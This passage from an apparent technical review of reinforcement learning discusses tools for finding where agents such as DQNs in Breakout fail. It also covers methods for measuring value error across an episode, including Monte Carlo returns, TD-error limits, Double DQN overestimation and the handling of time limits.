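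Eighteen people used the graph and ordinary videos to decide which extra demonstrations a robot needed. They rated the effort 37.6% lower with the graph, and 16 of them picked it when given the choice. But the researchers had retrained the robot on every option in advance, and the success rates of the chosen options did not differ reliably between the graph and the videos. Locating a failure also did not always lead to a fix. In a table-setting task, the robot improved after 30 new demonstrations with the milk carton on the left, where it had never been in the original demonstrations. In a longer cooking task, extra demonstrations of any one step made no significant difference.

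Bauer and colleagues also checked whether their clusters match meaningful steps of a task, using the opening and closing of the gripper as a reference. The match was weak, averaging 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they clustered the activations directly and 0.16 when they first compressed them with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. They still use UMAP because they find the resulting graphs easier to read. The number of clusters is also largely the user's choice.

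*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states by linking those that lie close together or often follow one another, then splitting this network into tightly connected parts. The group labels change within an episode as soon as the agent's behaviour changes, so brief periods of odd behaviour are less likely to disappear than under a wide window.

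Very small tasks don't require clustering. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) studied agents that learn values for reaching any chosen square of a grid. If both the grid and the agent are deterministic, every square has exactly one successor, so every path must end at the goal, at a wrong square where the agent stops, or in a loop. A program can list all of these paths. On an 8 by 8 grid, the success rate averaged 44% but varied widely between goals. A simple rule flagged a goal as failing if the agent would step into it from at most half of the neighbouring squares. Of the goals it flagged, 92% had low success, and it found 93% of all low-success goals.

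Breakout has far too many states to list, but a repeated state can still confirm a loop without a map. If a deterministic agent in a deterministic game returns to exactly the same game state with the same four frames as input, it will repeat the same actions forever. Sticky actions remove this guarantee because a randomly repeated button press can break the loop.

### Searching the agent's actions for stalling

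A loop also leaves a trace in the sequence of buttons the agent presses. In *DQNViz* (2018), Wang, Gou and colleagues wrote each Breakout action as a digit (0 for staying still, 1 for firing, 2 for right and 3 for left) and searched the resulting text with regular expressions, which describe text patterns. They used `(20*30*){5,}` to find at least five switches from right to left in a row, with or without pauses, which they call hesitating. They also looked for repeating movements, such as the same path from the left edge of the screen to the middle and back three times.

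The same method works on rewards. The pattern `10+10+40+40+70+7` matches two 1-point bricks, then two 4-point bricks, then two 7-point bricks, with steps without reward between them, as when the agent digs a tunnel from the bottom row to the top. `(70+){5,}` matches a run of at least five 7-point bricks.

Wang and colleagues saw that some of the DQN's random exploratory actions ended hesitation, while others interrupted a deliberate move and made the agent lose a life. So they let the agent act randomly only when the search detected hesitation or repetition. The table compares this rule with fixed rates of random action over 25,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last three columns are calculated from the others.

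| Random actions | Episodes | Total reward | Random steps | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Reward per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a detected pattern | 11.4 | 4,899 | 503 | 430 | 2,193 | 196 |
| 5% of steps | 16.6 | 4,199 | 1,269 | 253 | 1,506 | 168 |
| 2% of steps | 9.9 | 3,781 | 492 | 382 | 2,525 | 151 |

The first and last rows have almost the same number of random actions, so the difference between them comes from when those actions were taken. With a fixed rate of 2%, the agent survived longest but scored most slowly, which is consistent with spending part of each game keeping the ball in play without hitting bricks. Placing the random actions where the agent stalled raised the reward per episode by about 13% and shortened the episodes by about 13%, so the agent earned 30% more reward in the same number of steps.

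With 5% random actions, the agent earned more per step than with 2% but much less per episode. The extra random actions probably broke up more stalls but also lost more balls. The per-step comparison overstates how well the 5% agent played, because it started new games more often and a full wall is easier to hit than a few remaining bricks.

The rule changes only the agent's actions, so it doesn't correct the network's wrong predictions during a stall. Someone also has to know what stalling looks like before writing the pattern. Metz and colleagues point out that the method handles only movement along one line and a fixed set of actions, so it suits Breakout's paddle better than a submarine or a robot arm.

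### Proposing regions for a person to check

*VISITOR* leaves the judgement to the user but suggests where to look. Its clustering algorithm, ST-DBSCAN, groups states that are close both on the map and in time, and the user can name each group. Another view merges very similar states and highlights the points where the paths of different episodes or agents split. A third view plots the predicted value at each step against the reward the agent went on to collect in that episode. Metz and colleagues interpret a gap between the two curves as a sign that the agent needs more training in that part of the game. The gap is only a rough measure of value error, because luck affects the reward in a single episode.

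Six of the eight experts in the study noticed that a Breakout agent narrowly missed balls it should have caught, because of an imprecise action just before impact. The same number correctly suggested always taking the most probable action instead of sampling from the probabilities. In Ms. Pac-Man, most of the experts who compared two agents saw that the agents got stuck at the same places in different runs. Seaquest was harder, and only two of five experts worked out that the agent needed to collect divers before refilling its oxygen. The tool was therefore better at showing where play went wrong than at revealing a missing skill. The experts relied mainly on the reward curve at first and used the map less. One asked for a colour scale showing the number of steps until the end of the episode.

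Few such tools exist so far. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five visual toolkits, including DQNViz, and three works that map a network's internal representations.

### Comparing the values of two agents

A difference between two agents' value estimates for the same state can reveal a problem, even without information about when the state occurs in an episode. Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two groups of ten agents on Frostbite, a game where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. All used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. One group received only screen images, while the other also received masks marking the positions of the player, animals, floes and other objects. After ten million steps, the group with masks scored much higher.

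The researchers collected states from the best screen-only agent, arranged them with t-SNE, and coloured each state by the difference between the two groups' average predicted values. They then looked at the screens in the most strongly coloured clusters. The screen-only agents undervalued a finished igloo on a dark background, although entering it completes the level and they had seen such screens in training. They also did not lower their predicted values for several dangerous situations, including one where the player had finished the igloo but could not get back to land. In another cluster, the floes had begun to split apart, which happens only in the level after the dark igloos. The screen-only agents had not reached that level in training.

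Much of what the method found lies late in the game, although the method did not sort by time. A difference in value does not show which group is right. Both predictions can be correct, because a low value is accurate for an agent that would walk past the finished igloo. In one of the states that the object-based agents rated as dangerous, the agent that supplied the data survived. An error that both groups share would not appear on the map.

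*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this ambiguity by comparing rewards instead of predictions. The method records an agent's behaviour during safety tests, trains a "challenger" on the recordings, and starts both agents from the same state. If the challenger collects more reward, the original agent's policy is not the best available from that state. Across five simple control and walking tasks, the method found an average of 2,518 such starting states per task, 50% more than the methods it was compared with. Any advantage counted, however small, so many of these cases may be minor.

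He and colleagues also take a challenger's failure to win as evidence that the original agent is nearly optimal. This inference is weak because the challenger learned from the original agent's recordings and may share its weaknesses. An experimenter could examine late-episode states by starting both agents from saved moments late in a game.

### Generating states with extreme values

The methods so far examine states that an agent has visited. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate new ones. They train a second network on 10,000 frames of an agent's play to compress each screen into a short code and rebuild the screen from it. The training puts extra weight on the pixels that matter to the agent and requires the agent to respond to the rebuilt screen as it did to the original. The researchers then adjust the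 code step by step until the rebuilt screen meets a chosen target. One target is a soft version of the highest Q-value:

$$T(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the predicted value of action $i$, and a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true maximum. Making $T$ small produces screens where the agent predicts a low value for even the best action. Other targets maximize the predicted value of one chosen action, or widen the gap between the predicted values of the best and worst actions.

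For a Seaquest agent, the researchers generated screens that maximised the value of each action. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. Such screens appeared for every action, even though going up is the only sensible one in that situation. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned to surface in time, and when they let it play, suffocation was its main cause of death. This confirms that the agent behaved badly, but not that its values were wrong. The agents used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps ahead to 0.6%. A high value with little oxygen left can therefore be correct if there are still points to earn before the oxygen runs out.

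The researchers also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then generated 16 scenes that the agent predicted would go badly. The scenes contained other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collision with a person. In a second simulation, where pedestrians were looking at their phones, the car ran people over. This simulation is stronger evidence than the generated scenes, because the network that generated them had also learned from careful pedestrians and may have been unable to draw someone stepping in front of the car.

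Late-episode states pose the same problem. If an agent seldom gets far in a game, the 10,000 frames contain few late screens for the generator to learn from. The generator can go somewhat beyond its training data, since 73% of the generated driving scenes differed from the most similar training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But a new picture may show a situation that cannot occur in the task, and rebuilt screens can lose details that matter. When Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play from rebuilt screens instead of the real ones, the Pong score stayed at 14, but the Q*bert score fell from 64 to 31.

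## How is value error measured against position in the episode?

An agent can play badly in a region and still predict its returns there accurately, so measuring value error requires comparing its predictions with the true values of the same states. In a simulator, an experimenter can estimate those true values by restoring a saved state, letting the agent play on from it many times, and averaging the returns. Doing this for states from every part of the episode gives a curve of value error against episode time.

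### Making the curve

1. Freeze the network's weights and let the agent play a few hundred episodes. At regular intervals, save the simulator's state, the last four frames, the network's predictions and the score. Once the episode is over, add the number of steps since its start, the number until its end, and the fraction completed.
2. From each saved state, continue $n$ runs under the same policy, each with its own random seed.
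3. Compute the discounted return $R_i$ of each run and average the returns. This is the Monte Carlo estimate of the state's true value.
4. Subtract the average from the prediction $\hat V(s)$, which for a DQN is the highest predicted Q-value:

$$e(s) = \hat V(s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

5. Sort the states into bins by one of the clocks, and plot the mean of $e$ and the mean of $|e|$ in each bin. Repeat for the other clocks.

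A positive mean of $e$ shows overestimation. The mean of $|e|$ is needed too, because positive and negative errors can cancel. If half the states in a bin are valued 3 too high and half 3 too low, the mean signed error is 0 and the mean absolute error is 3.

The returns must measure the same quantity that the network learned to predict. If training clipped the rewards, the experimenter must also clip them in the continued runs. Otherwise, an accurate prediction for a screen full of 7-point bricks would look seven times too low. If a training episode ended at each lost life, the runs must end there too. The runs must also use the policy that the predictions refer to. A DQN predicts returns under greedy play, so an agent taking 5% random actions would lose extra balls and make accurate predictions look too high.

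Some runs never end, and cutting them off leaves out later rewards. With clipped rewards and a discount of 0.99, stopping after 500 steps lowers the average by at most $0.99^{500}/(1-0.99)$, or 0.66, and stopping after 1,000 steps by at most 0.004.

### One return or many?

A method that needs less computation uses only the return the agent collected in the original episode, with no extra runs. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) chose this method in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because running the policy several times from every state is impractical during training. They recorded each prediction when the agent reached the state, then compared it with the observed return at the end of the episode. A single return matches the state's true value on average, but it is noisy.

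If both the game and the policy are deterministic, one run gives the exact value. With sticky actions or a stochastic policy, the noise in the measured value depends on how much returns vary between runs. The table assumes normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 5. Its last column shows the mean absolute error that a perfect prediction would appear to have.

| Runs per state | Standard error of the average return | Apparent absolute error of a perfect prediction |
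|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 256 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Some checks of language-model critics use 256 runs. The signed curve needs far fewer, because the noise also averages out across the states in a bin. Single returns from 400 separate games would give that bin's mean a standard error of 0.25. The games must be separate because neighbouring steps of one game share most of their future rewards. In the absolute curve, the noise does not average out with a larger bin. An experimenter can instead average the squared errors and subtract the noise, which is the variance of the returns divided by $n$.

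Dorka and colleagues divided each absolute error by the absolute value of the return, to make tasks with different reward scales comparable. The division is undefined in a loop without rewards, where the return is 0. To correct the critic during training, they also summed the signed differences over roughly the last 5,000 steps and raised or lowered all its targets according to the sum. On six simulated control tasks, this reduced the average error compared with fixed settings. However, a correction based on one sum cannot respond to errors that change over the episode, because overestimates late in the episode cancel underestimates early on.

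### Which episodes reach a late bin

Only long episodes contribute states to the late bins when the clock counts from the start. The curve can therefore change because the mix of episodes changes. Suppose an agent plays 100 games. Half end at step 500 and the other half at step 2,000, and the errors are constant within each game:

| Games | Mean error, steps 0–500 | Mean error, steps 500–2,000 |
|---|---|---|
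| 50 short games | +5 | no states |
| 50 long games | 0 | 0 |
| All games | +2.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the error seems to disappear over time, but it stayed constant within every game. Plotting the long games separately from start to finish reveals this mistake, and printing the number of games in each bin helps readers watch for it.

Counting back from the end causes a different problem when the experimenter uses single returns, because a state's position then depends on when the game ended. For example, an agent may have an even chance of losing its last ball at once or surviving to earn 10. The true value of that state is 5, and the network correctly predicts 5. If the game ends there, the state goes in the last bin with a return of 0 and the prediction looks 5 too high, while if the game continues, the state goes in an earlier bin with a return of 10 and the prediction looks 5 too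 low. Measuring position as a fraction of the episode has the same flaw. Fresh runs from the saved state remove the problem because the original game's outcome doesn't affect them.

Time limits also distort the errors measured in late bins. Dorka and colleagues tested tasks that stop after 1,000 steps, with a critic trained to ignore the time limit and predict rewards beyond it. (Whether a critic should do this depends on the task.) The observed returns lack those later rewards, so the researchers left out the last 100 steps of every episode that the time limit ended. This removes only the worst cases. If rewards arrive steadily and the discount is 0.99, the return observed 100 steps before the cut-off still lacks 37% of the value that the critic should predict. The missing share is 5% at 300 steps before the cut-off and 0.7% at 500. Dropping steps also removes states that a study of late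 errors needs, so continuing episodes past the time limit is better where the simulator allows it.

### Why the training loss misses the error

In the Breakout loop without rewards, a network that predicts 2.0 for every state has a value error of 2.0, but with a discount of 0.99 its TD error is only −0.02 at each step. A loss that squares the TD error makes the relative difference larger, since the squared TD error is 0.0004 and the squared value error is 4.

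The factor of 100 between the two errors comes from the discount. Let $\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$ be the TD error and $\Delta(s) = \hat V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ the value error. The true value satisfies $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')]$. Writing each prediction in $\delta$ as the true value plus its error makes the true values cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s')] - \Delta(s)$$

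If the error is the same number $c$ in both states, this becomes $\mathbb{E}[\delta] = -(1-\gamma)c$, and therefore

$$|c| = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[\delta]|}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 for a discount of 0.95, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derived the same relation using the Bellman error, which is the expected TD error, and showed that it is only loosely linked to value error. With a discount of 0.99, predictions that are all 1 too high have a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each prediction is instead randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, the average Bellman error is 1. An average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

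The problem also appeared in their experiments on standard benchmarks. They trained value functions on a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated. Minimizing the Bellman error directly produced the lowest Bellman error, but a higher value error than an iterative method that, like a DQN, holds its targets fixed for a while.

When data are missing, the TD error can be zero even if the value estimates are wrong. Suppose the data contain a step from state A to state B with zero reward, but no step onwards from B. If the network predicts $C$ for A and $C/\gamma$ for B, the TD error is exactly 0 for any $C$. The same can happen in a DQN's latest states, because the target for a recorded step may depend on an action that the agent has never tried in the next state. A low loss near the limit of the agent's experience is therefore especially weak evidence that its value estimates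 are accurate.

The signed TD errors do contain the value error as long as they stay in order. For a greedy agent with frozen weights, adding them up along an episode makes the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots = R_t - \hat V(s_t)$$

In the loop, the sum is $-0.02 \times 100 = -2$, which is the full gap. Training loses this information because it draws transitions in random order and squares each error separately. For the same reason, a plot of squared TD errors against episode time cannot replace a plot of value errors.

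"TD error" can also refer to two different quantities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares the usual one, target minus prediction, with the change in a prediction after an update, divided by the step size. The two are equal if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action in a table. In a linear model updated on one transition at a time, the change-based error equals the usual one multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector. Extra layers and batch updates can increase the difference. On Breakout, the gap was larger for a DQN with 6.7 million weights than for one with 0.4 million, and it shrank as learning stabilized. The sum above holds only for target minus prediction, so adding up the change-based error can give the wrong value error.

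### Overestimation and Double DQN

The loop example explains why the loss doesn't reveal an error, but not why the error would persist through training. If the network fitted its targets exactly and all actions had the same prediction, each refresh of the target network would multiply that prediction, initially 2.0, by 0.99. It would halve after 69 refreshes and eventually approach zero.

The maximum in the Q-learning target can sustain the overestimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that when all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their predictions average zero with mean square $C$, the highest prediction is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With Breakout's four actions, a root-mean-square error of 0.035 makes the highest prediction at least 0.02 too high. Suppose the predictions for each state in the loop average 1.98 and the highest is 2.00. The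 target for every action is then $0.99 \times 2.00 = 1.98$, which equals the current average. The overestimate can last as long as noise in the fit keeps one action's prediction 0.02 above the average.

Double DQN weakens this feedback because the target network, which evaluates the chosen action, does not share all of the main network's errors. To support the method, van Hasselt and colleagues compared predicted with actual values in 2015, an early large-scale measurement of value error in DQNs. They averaged the predictions over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps and found varying amounts of overestimation in all 49 games they tested. Overestimation was not always harmful, since the DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimated values. Across the 49 games, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. Sorting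 the evaluation steps by their time in the episode would have shown how the error changed over an episode, with little extra work.

In a smaller demonstration in the same paper, the researchers fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states, using different samples for each of ten actions. The errors were larger where the samples were further apart, and the highest of the ten estimates was too high almost everywhere. Late-episode states are usually sparse in the replay buffer, so their values could be overestimated more, and a curve of value error against position might rise late in the episode. However, the demonstration did not involve episodes, and a neural network may fill gaps differently from a polynomial.

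Double DQN did not remove the overestimation. Its target network is a delayed copy of the main network, so their errors remain correlated. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes an agent that trains two sets of Q-values on different batches, using each set to evaluate the action that the other rates highest. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation further, and the agent outscored Double DQN in 47. The measurement covered every step of the episodes completed within an evaluation phase. Long games are more likely to be unfinished when the phase ends and therefore excluded, so the figures may slightly underrepresent late states.

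### State values can miss a fatal action

State values can stay high right up to a fatal mistake. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) tracked a critic's predictions in LavaCrossing, a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. In the last state before a fatal move, the critic valued that move at 0.109 after 55,000 training steps and −0.007 after 200,000. The true value is 0, so the critic had learned the danger. But the value of the state was 0.760, because a state's value is the highest value over all actions and the agent could still have moved away from the lava.

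Both predictions can be accurate. The state value does not apply to the action taken, so the gap between 0.760 and the observed return of 0 is not a value error. An experimenter can instead compare the return with the Q-value of the chosen action. Testing the other actions requires further runs that each start with one of those actions and then follow the policy.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that bids in auctions. It fixed a state with two decisions left, varied the current bid, calculated the immediate result exactly, and estimated the final reward from Monte Carlo runs under the same policy. The true value of a bid jumps just above a threshold, but the critic's values fell there from about 0 to about −5, so the critic favoured the wrong side. This establishes a value error that changes which action looks best, though only in one training run.

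Comparing the values of two actions is less conclusive without such runs. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026), an agent learned to dose a cancer drug by imitating a successful teacher, then got worse when trained further with reinforcement learning. Along the teacher's path to a cure, the critic's value was higher for the worse policy's dose than for the teacher's in 96% of states. The average gap was 0.35 in the early drug-free phase and 1.83 in the later maintenance phase, which suggests the critic's ranking was worse late in treatment. But a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first action. One correct dose followed by many wrong ones may be worth no more than a wrong dose, so part of the gap could be accurate.

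### When does the agent expect its rewards?

A predicted value of 2.0 could mean two bricks soon or many bricks much later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases with Temporal Reward Decomposition. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards. These outputs add up to the action's ordinary Q-value.

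The first output learns from the observed reward. Each later output learns from the preceding output's prediction in the next state, because both refer to the same moment. The last output also learns from its own value in the next state. The researchers retrained existing DQNs this way on three Atari games, and the new agents performed as well as the originals. In Breakout, an agent with $N=25$ scored 399, compared with 387 for the original. Training ran about 10% slower.

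With $N=40$, the predictions for one Breakout screen showed a likely reward about every 15 steps, which is roughly how often the ball returns to the wall. Since a clipped reward in Breakout is either 0 or 1, each undiscounted prediction can be read as the probability of hitting a brick at that step, which is easy to check by continuing the game many times from that screen. If the network predicts an 80% chance of hitting a brick in 15 steps, but only 20 of 100 runs hit one then, the experimenter knows that the prediction for that step is wrong.

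In a loop without rewards, an error in the first 40 outputs cannot sustain itself, because each output depends on a nearer one and the nearest depends on the observed reward. Only the last output can sustain an error, and the factor of 100 still applies to it. If rewards arrive steadily and the discount is 0.99, this output covers 67% of the value, the share that lies more than 40 steps ahead. The method can group steps, and using five per output would extend the 40 outputs to 200 steps and reduce that share to 13%. Towers and colleagues found that the retrained network's Q-values were close to the original's on average, but its errors in rare late states could still differ.

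### Traces of single episodes

Plotting predictions over one episode is quick and can suggest where to measure error. Sharony and colleagues used a fixed episode of DoorKey, in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. They replayed the episode through copies of the critic saved at different points in training and plotted how much the prediction changed across each window of 32 steps. The curves were flat early in training but later rose around events such as picking up the key. Because the curves show only changes in the prediction, a constant error would not affect them.

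Such a trace is easier to interpret alongside a measure of progress. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) plotted a value estimate and the distance to the goal for simulated four-legged robots in mazes. In successful episodes, the estimate rose as the distance fell. One robot circled in a small area for the whole episode, and its estimate was noisy, with no trend. The plotted "value" estimates the immediate reward at each position, not the return, so it cannot be compared directly with the rewards that followed.

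## When should a value estimate depend on the time remaining?

A prediction that rises or falls steadily over an episode may be correct, because the true value often changes with time too. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step until a time limit ends the episode. With a discount of 0.99 and $k$ steps left, the value is

$$V_k = 1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{k-1} = \frac{1-0.99^k}{1-0.99}$$

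With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 63.4 with 100, 9.6 with 10 and 1 on the last step. An accurate critic's estimates must therefore fall steeply near the end of the episode, even if the agent does the same thing throughout.

### One value for states that look alike

Many agents cannot predict this fall because their input doesn't include the time. If the screen looks the same at every step, the network always gives the same prediction, and training on squared errors pulls that prediction towards the average of the true values. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that average is 90.1.

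| Steps left | True value | Error of a constant prediction of 90.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | −9.9 |
| 100 | 63.4 | +26.7 |
| 10 | 9.6 | +80.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | +89.1 |

The prediction is slightly too low for the first 770 steps and too high for the last 230. The signed errors average to zero over the whole episode, so an experimenter can see them only by sorting them by time.

Bootstrapping leads to almost the same number. Without a clock, the time limit looks like a 1-in-1,000 chance of the episode ending at any step, so the prediction settles where $v = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.999\,v$, or 91.0. The TD error is then 0.09 at most steps and −90 at the time limit, and that one step contributes more than 99% of the squared error. Unlike the error in a loop without rewards, this error shows up in the training loss, but more training cannot remove it because no single number fits every step. *A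 Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) describes a hidden clock as a possible source of such an error floor, which adding the clock to the input can remove.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing the agent how much time remains if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the paper proposes that the learning target include the rewards that would have followed the cut-off.

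### When the limit is part of the task

Pardo and colleagues make an agent aware of time by adding the remaining time, scaled from −1 to 1, to its input. If the time limit never changes, the time since the start works equally well. They tested this with PPO on InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1 at each step. With the time input, the critic quickly learned the correct decline in value, which is exponential with discounting and linear without it. Without the time input, the critic slowly and incorrectly learned a constant value.

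Giving agents a clock also often improved their scores across 19 simulated control tasks. With a discount of 0.99, agents without a clock often kept up with the others at first and then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues explain that better agents survive until the time limit more often, so they see more conflicting returns from states that look alike. Without discounting, agents without a clock often failed completely.

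The time remaining can also change the best action. In a small example from the same paper, an agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, where it receives a reward of -1 at every further step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't observe the time remaining cannot learn this. Something similar happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that observed the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended. The fall that would have followed could not reduce its reward, so a critic that left the fall out of its value estimates was correct.

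Bootstrapping can also make unreachable rewards look reachable. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a cost of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. Without a clock, the value of a cell next to the larger goal is 49. For cells further away, the target includes the value of the next cell $s'$ in two cases out of three, which gives

$$v(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99\, v(s')$$

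The estimated values are therefore about 31 at two moves from the larger goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. But an agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, so its best option is to stay still, which gives that cell a true value of 0. An agent without a clock heads for the goal anyway. Methods that learn from complete returns avoid this error, but they still cannot learn when to jump in the two-state example.

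Seeing the time remaining can help language model agents too. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that agents told only the total time limit at the start did worse than agents that also saw the remaining seconds at every turn. This result concerns the agents' behaviour, not value estimates.

However, an agent with a clock may treat elapsed time as a measure of progress. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines robots that learned repetitive tasks by imitating demonstrations. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions at 89% of steps in one task and 80% in another. After an idle period, the robots' policies overestimated their progress. A critic with a clock could make the same mistake in Breakout, where time passes during a loop but the number of bricks doesn't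 change.

Sometimes the relevant time is the time since a subtask began. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) considers an agent in a grid of four rooms that picks a destination, heads for it for a fixed number of steps, and then picks again. The agent can reach the same square with different numbers of steps left before its next choice. Its expected return was 0.241 when each choice lasted four steps and 0.136 when it lasted eight. An evaluation that tracks only the square would not account for when the agent's behaviour is about to change.

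### When the limit is only for training

Experimenters often cut episodes short to expose an agent to more varied situations, even though the task has no time limit. Partial-episode bootstrapping corrects for this by keeping the usual bootstrapped target even at the step where time runs out. It uses the reward alone as the target only when the task really ends, for example because the robot falls.

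In the example with a reward of 1 per step, every state then gets a value of 100, which is correct for a task that continues forever. The last state before the cut-off is therefore worth 1 if the time limit is part of the task and 100 if it is not.

With this change, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In a grid world with a 200-step limit, ordinary Q-learning got much worse as the replay buffer grew, but with partial-episode bootstrapping the buffer's size made almost no difference. Pardo and colleagues argue that the pattern of time-outs changes with the agent's behaviour, so treating time-outs as real endings makes old transitions misleading.

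The distinction between real endings and cut-offs is now well known. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping through time limits as standard practice for agents that learn from stored data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction as the most important implementation detail.

Bootstrapping at a time limit is still easy to get wrong, as Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap*. They train walking robots in a simulator that resets a robot as soon as time runs out and returns the first state of the next episode. Bootstrapping from that state would use the value of a fresh start. Instead, they store the state just before the reset and recompute its value at every update, because the critic and policy keep changing while the transition is in the replay buffer.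 With this and several other changes, soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay buffer, matched PPO's rewards on seven robots. They did not test the time-limit correction separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

Another option is to let episodes run past the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends them until the missing rewards can add up to no more than a chosen tolerance. With a discount of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, this takes 459 extra steps.

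A fixed set of robot recordings doesn't allow running an episode longer or restarting it from a saved state. A run that timed out may have been hopeless or seconds from success, and counting it as a failure makes the value estimates too low. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by using the successful runs. If a state in a timed-out run resembles one from which a robot later succeeded, it gets a similarly optimistic value, and bootstrapping passes this value back to earlier states.

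In tests on picking up a bowl, fitting a nut onto a peg and folding a cloth, the method was the most likely of those compared to predict success in time for states that did lead to success. In cloth folding, it scored more than twice as high on this measure as the next best method. But it was consistently the worst at predicting that a timed-out run would not succeed soon. Some of those runs were hopeless, but their states looked like states from successful runs.

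### Critics that memorise the length of a level

The time remaining can matter even without a time limit. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) studied Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. In one, Ninja, the agent moves right and earns 10 when it reaches the goal. The paper shows two Ninja levels that begin with equivalent scenes on different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with the paper's discount of 0.999, the starting values are $10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76$ and $10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51$.

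The critic predicted a higher value for the shorter level, although the first screen does not show how long the level is. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that it had memorised features such as the background. Over the course of one training level, its predictions rose almost linearly, as the true values do. An agent trained on 10,000 levels instead of 200 showed no such trend. It had too many levels to memorise, and for a new level the best prediction from the first screen is an average over all levels.

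The critic may have mainly memorised which levels the agent tends to fail, rather than how long each level is. The two starting values differ by only 0.25, and PPO's average score on the Ninja training levels was 7.3, so it reached the goal in about 73% of games. Knowing which levels the agent tends to fail would therefore improve the predictions far more than knowing their lengths.

PPO agents often use one network for both the policy and the critic, so features memorised for the critic can also influence the actions. In most of the games, agents trained on more levels had a higher value loss but also a higher score on unseen levels. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore gives the critic its own network. The policy network also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The advantage depends less on the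 number of steps left than the value does.

Their second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove information about time from the policy's features. A separate network, the discriminator, receives the features of two frames from the same episode and outputs the probability $D$ that the first of them came earlier. The policy network then learns to minimise

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

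This is lowest when $D$ is one half, meaning that the discriminator does no better than chance. The critic's network is exempt, so it can still learn how far the level has progressed.

The table gives average scores over the 16 games after training on 200 levels, as a percentage of PPO's. PPG is an earlier method that also trains the policy and critic in separate phases.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
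|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

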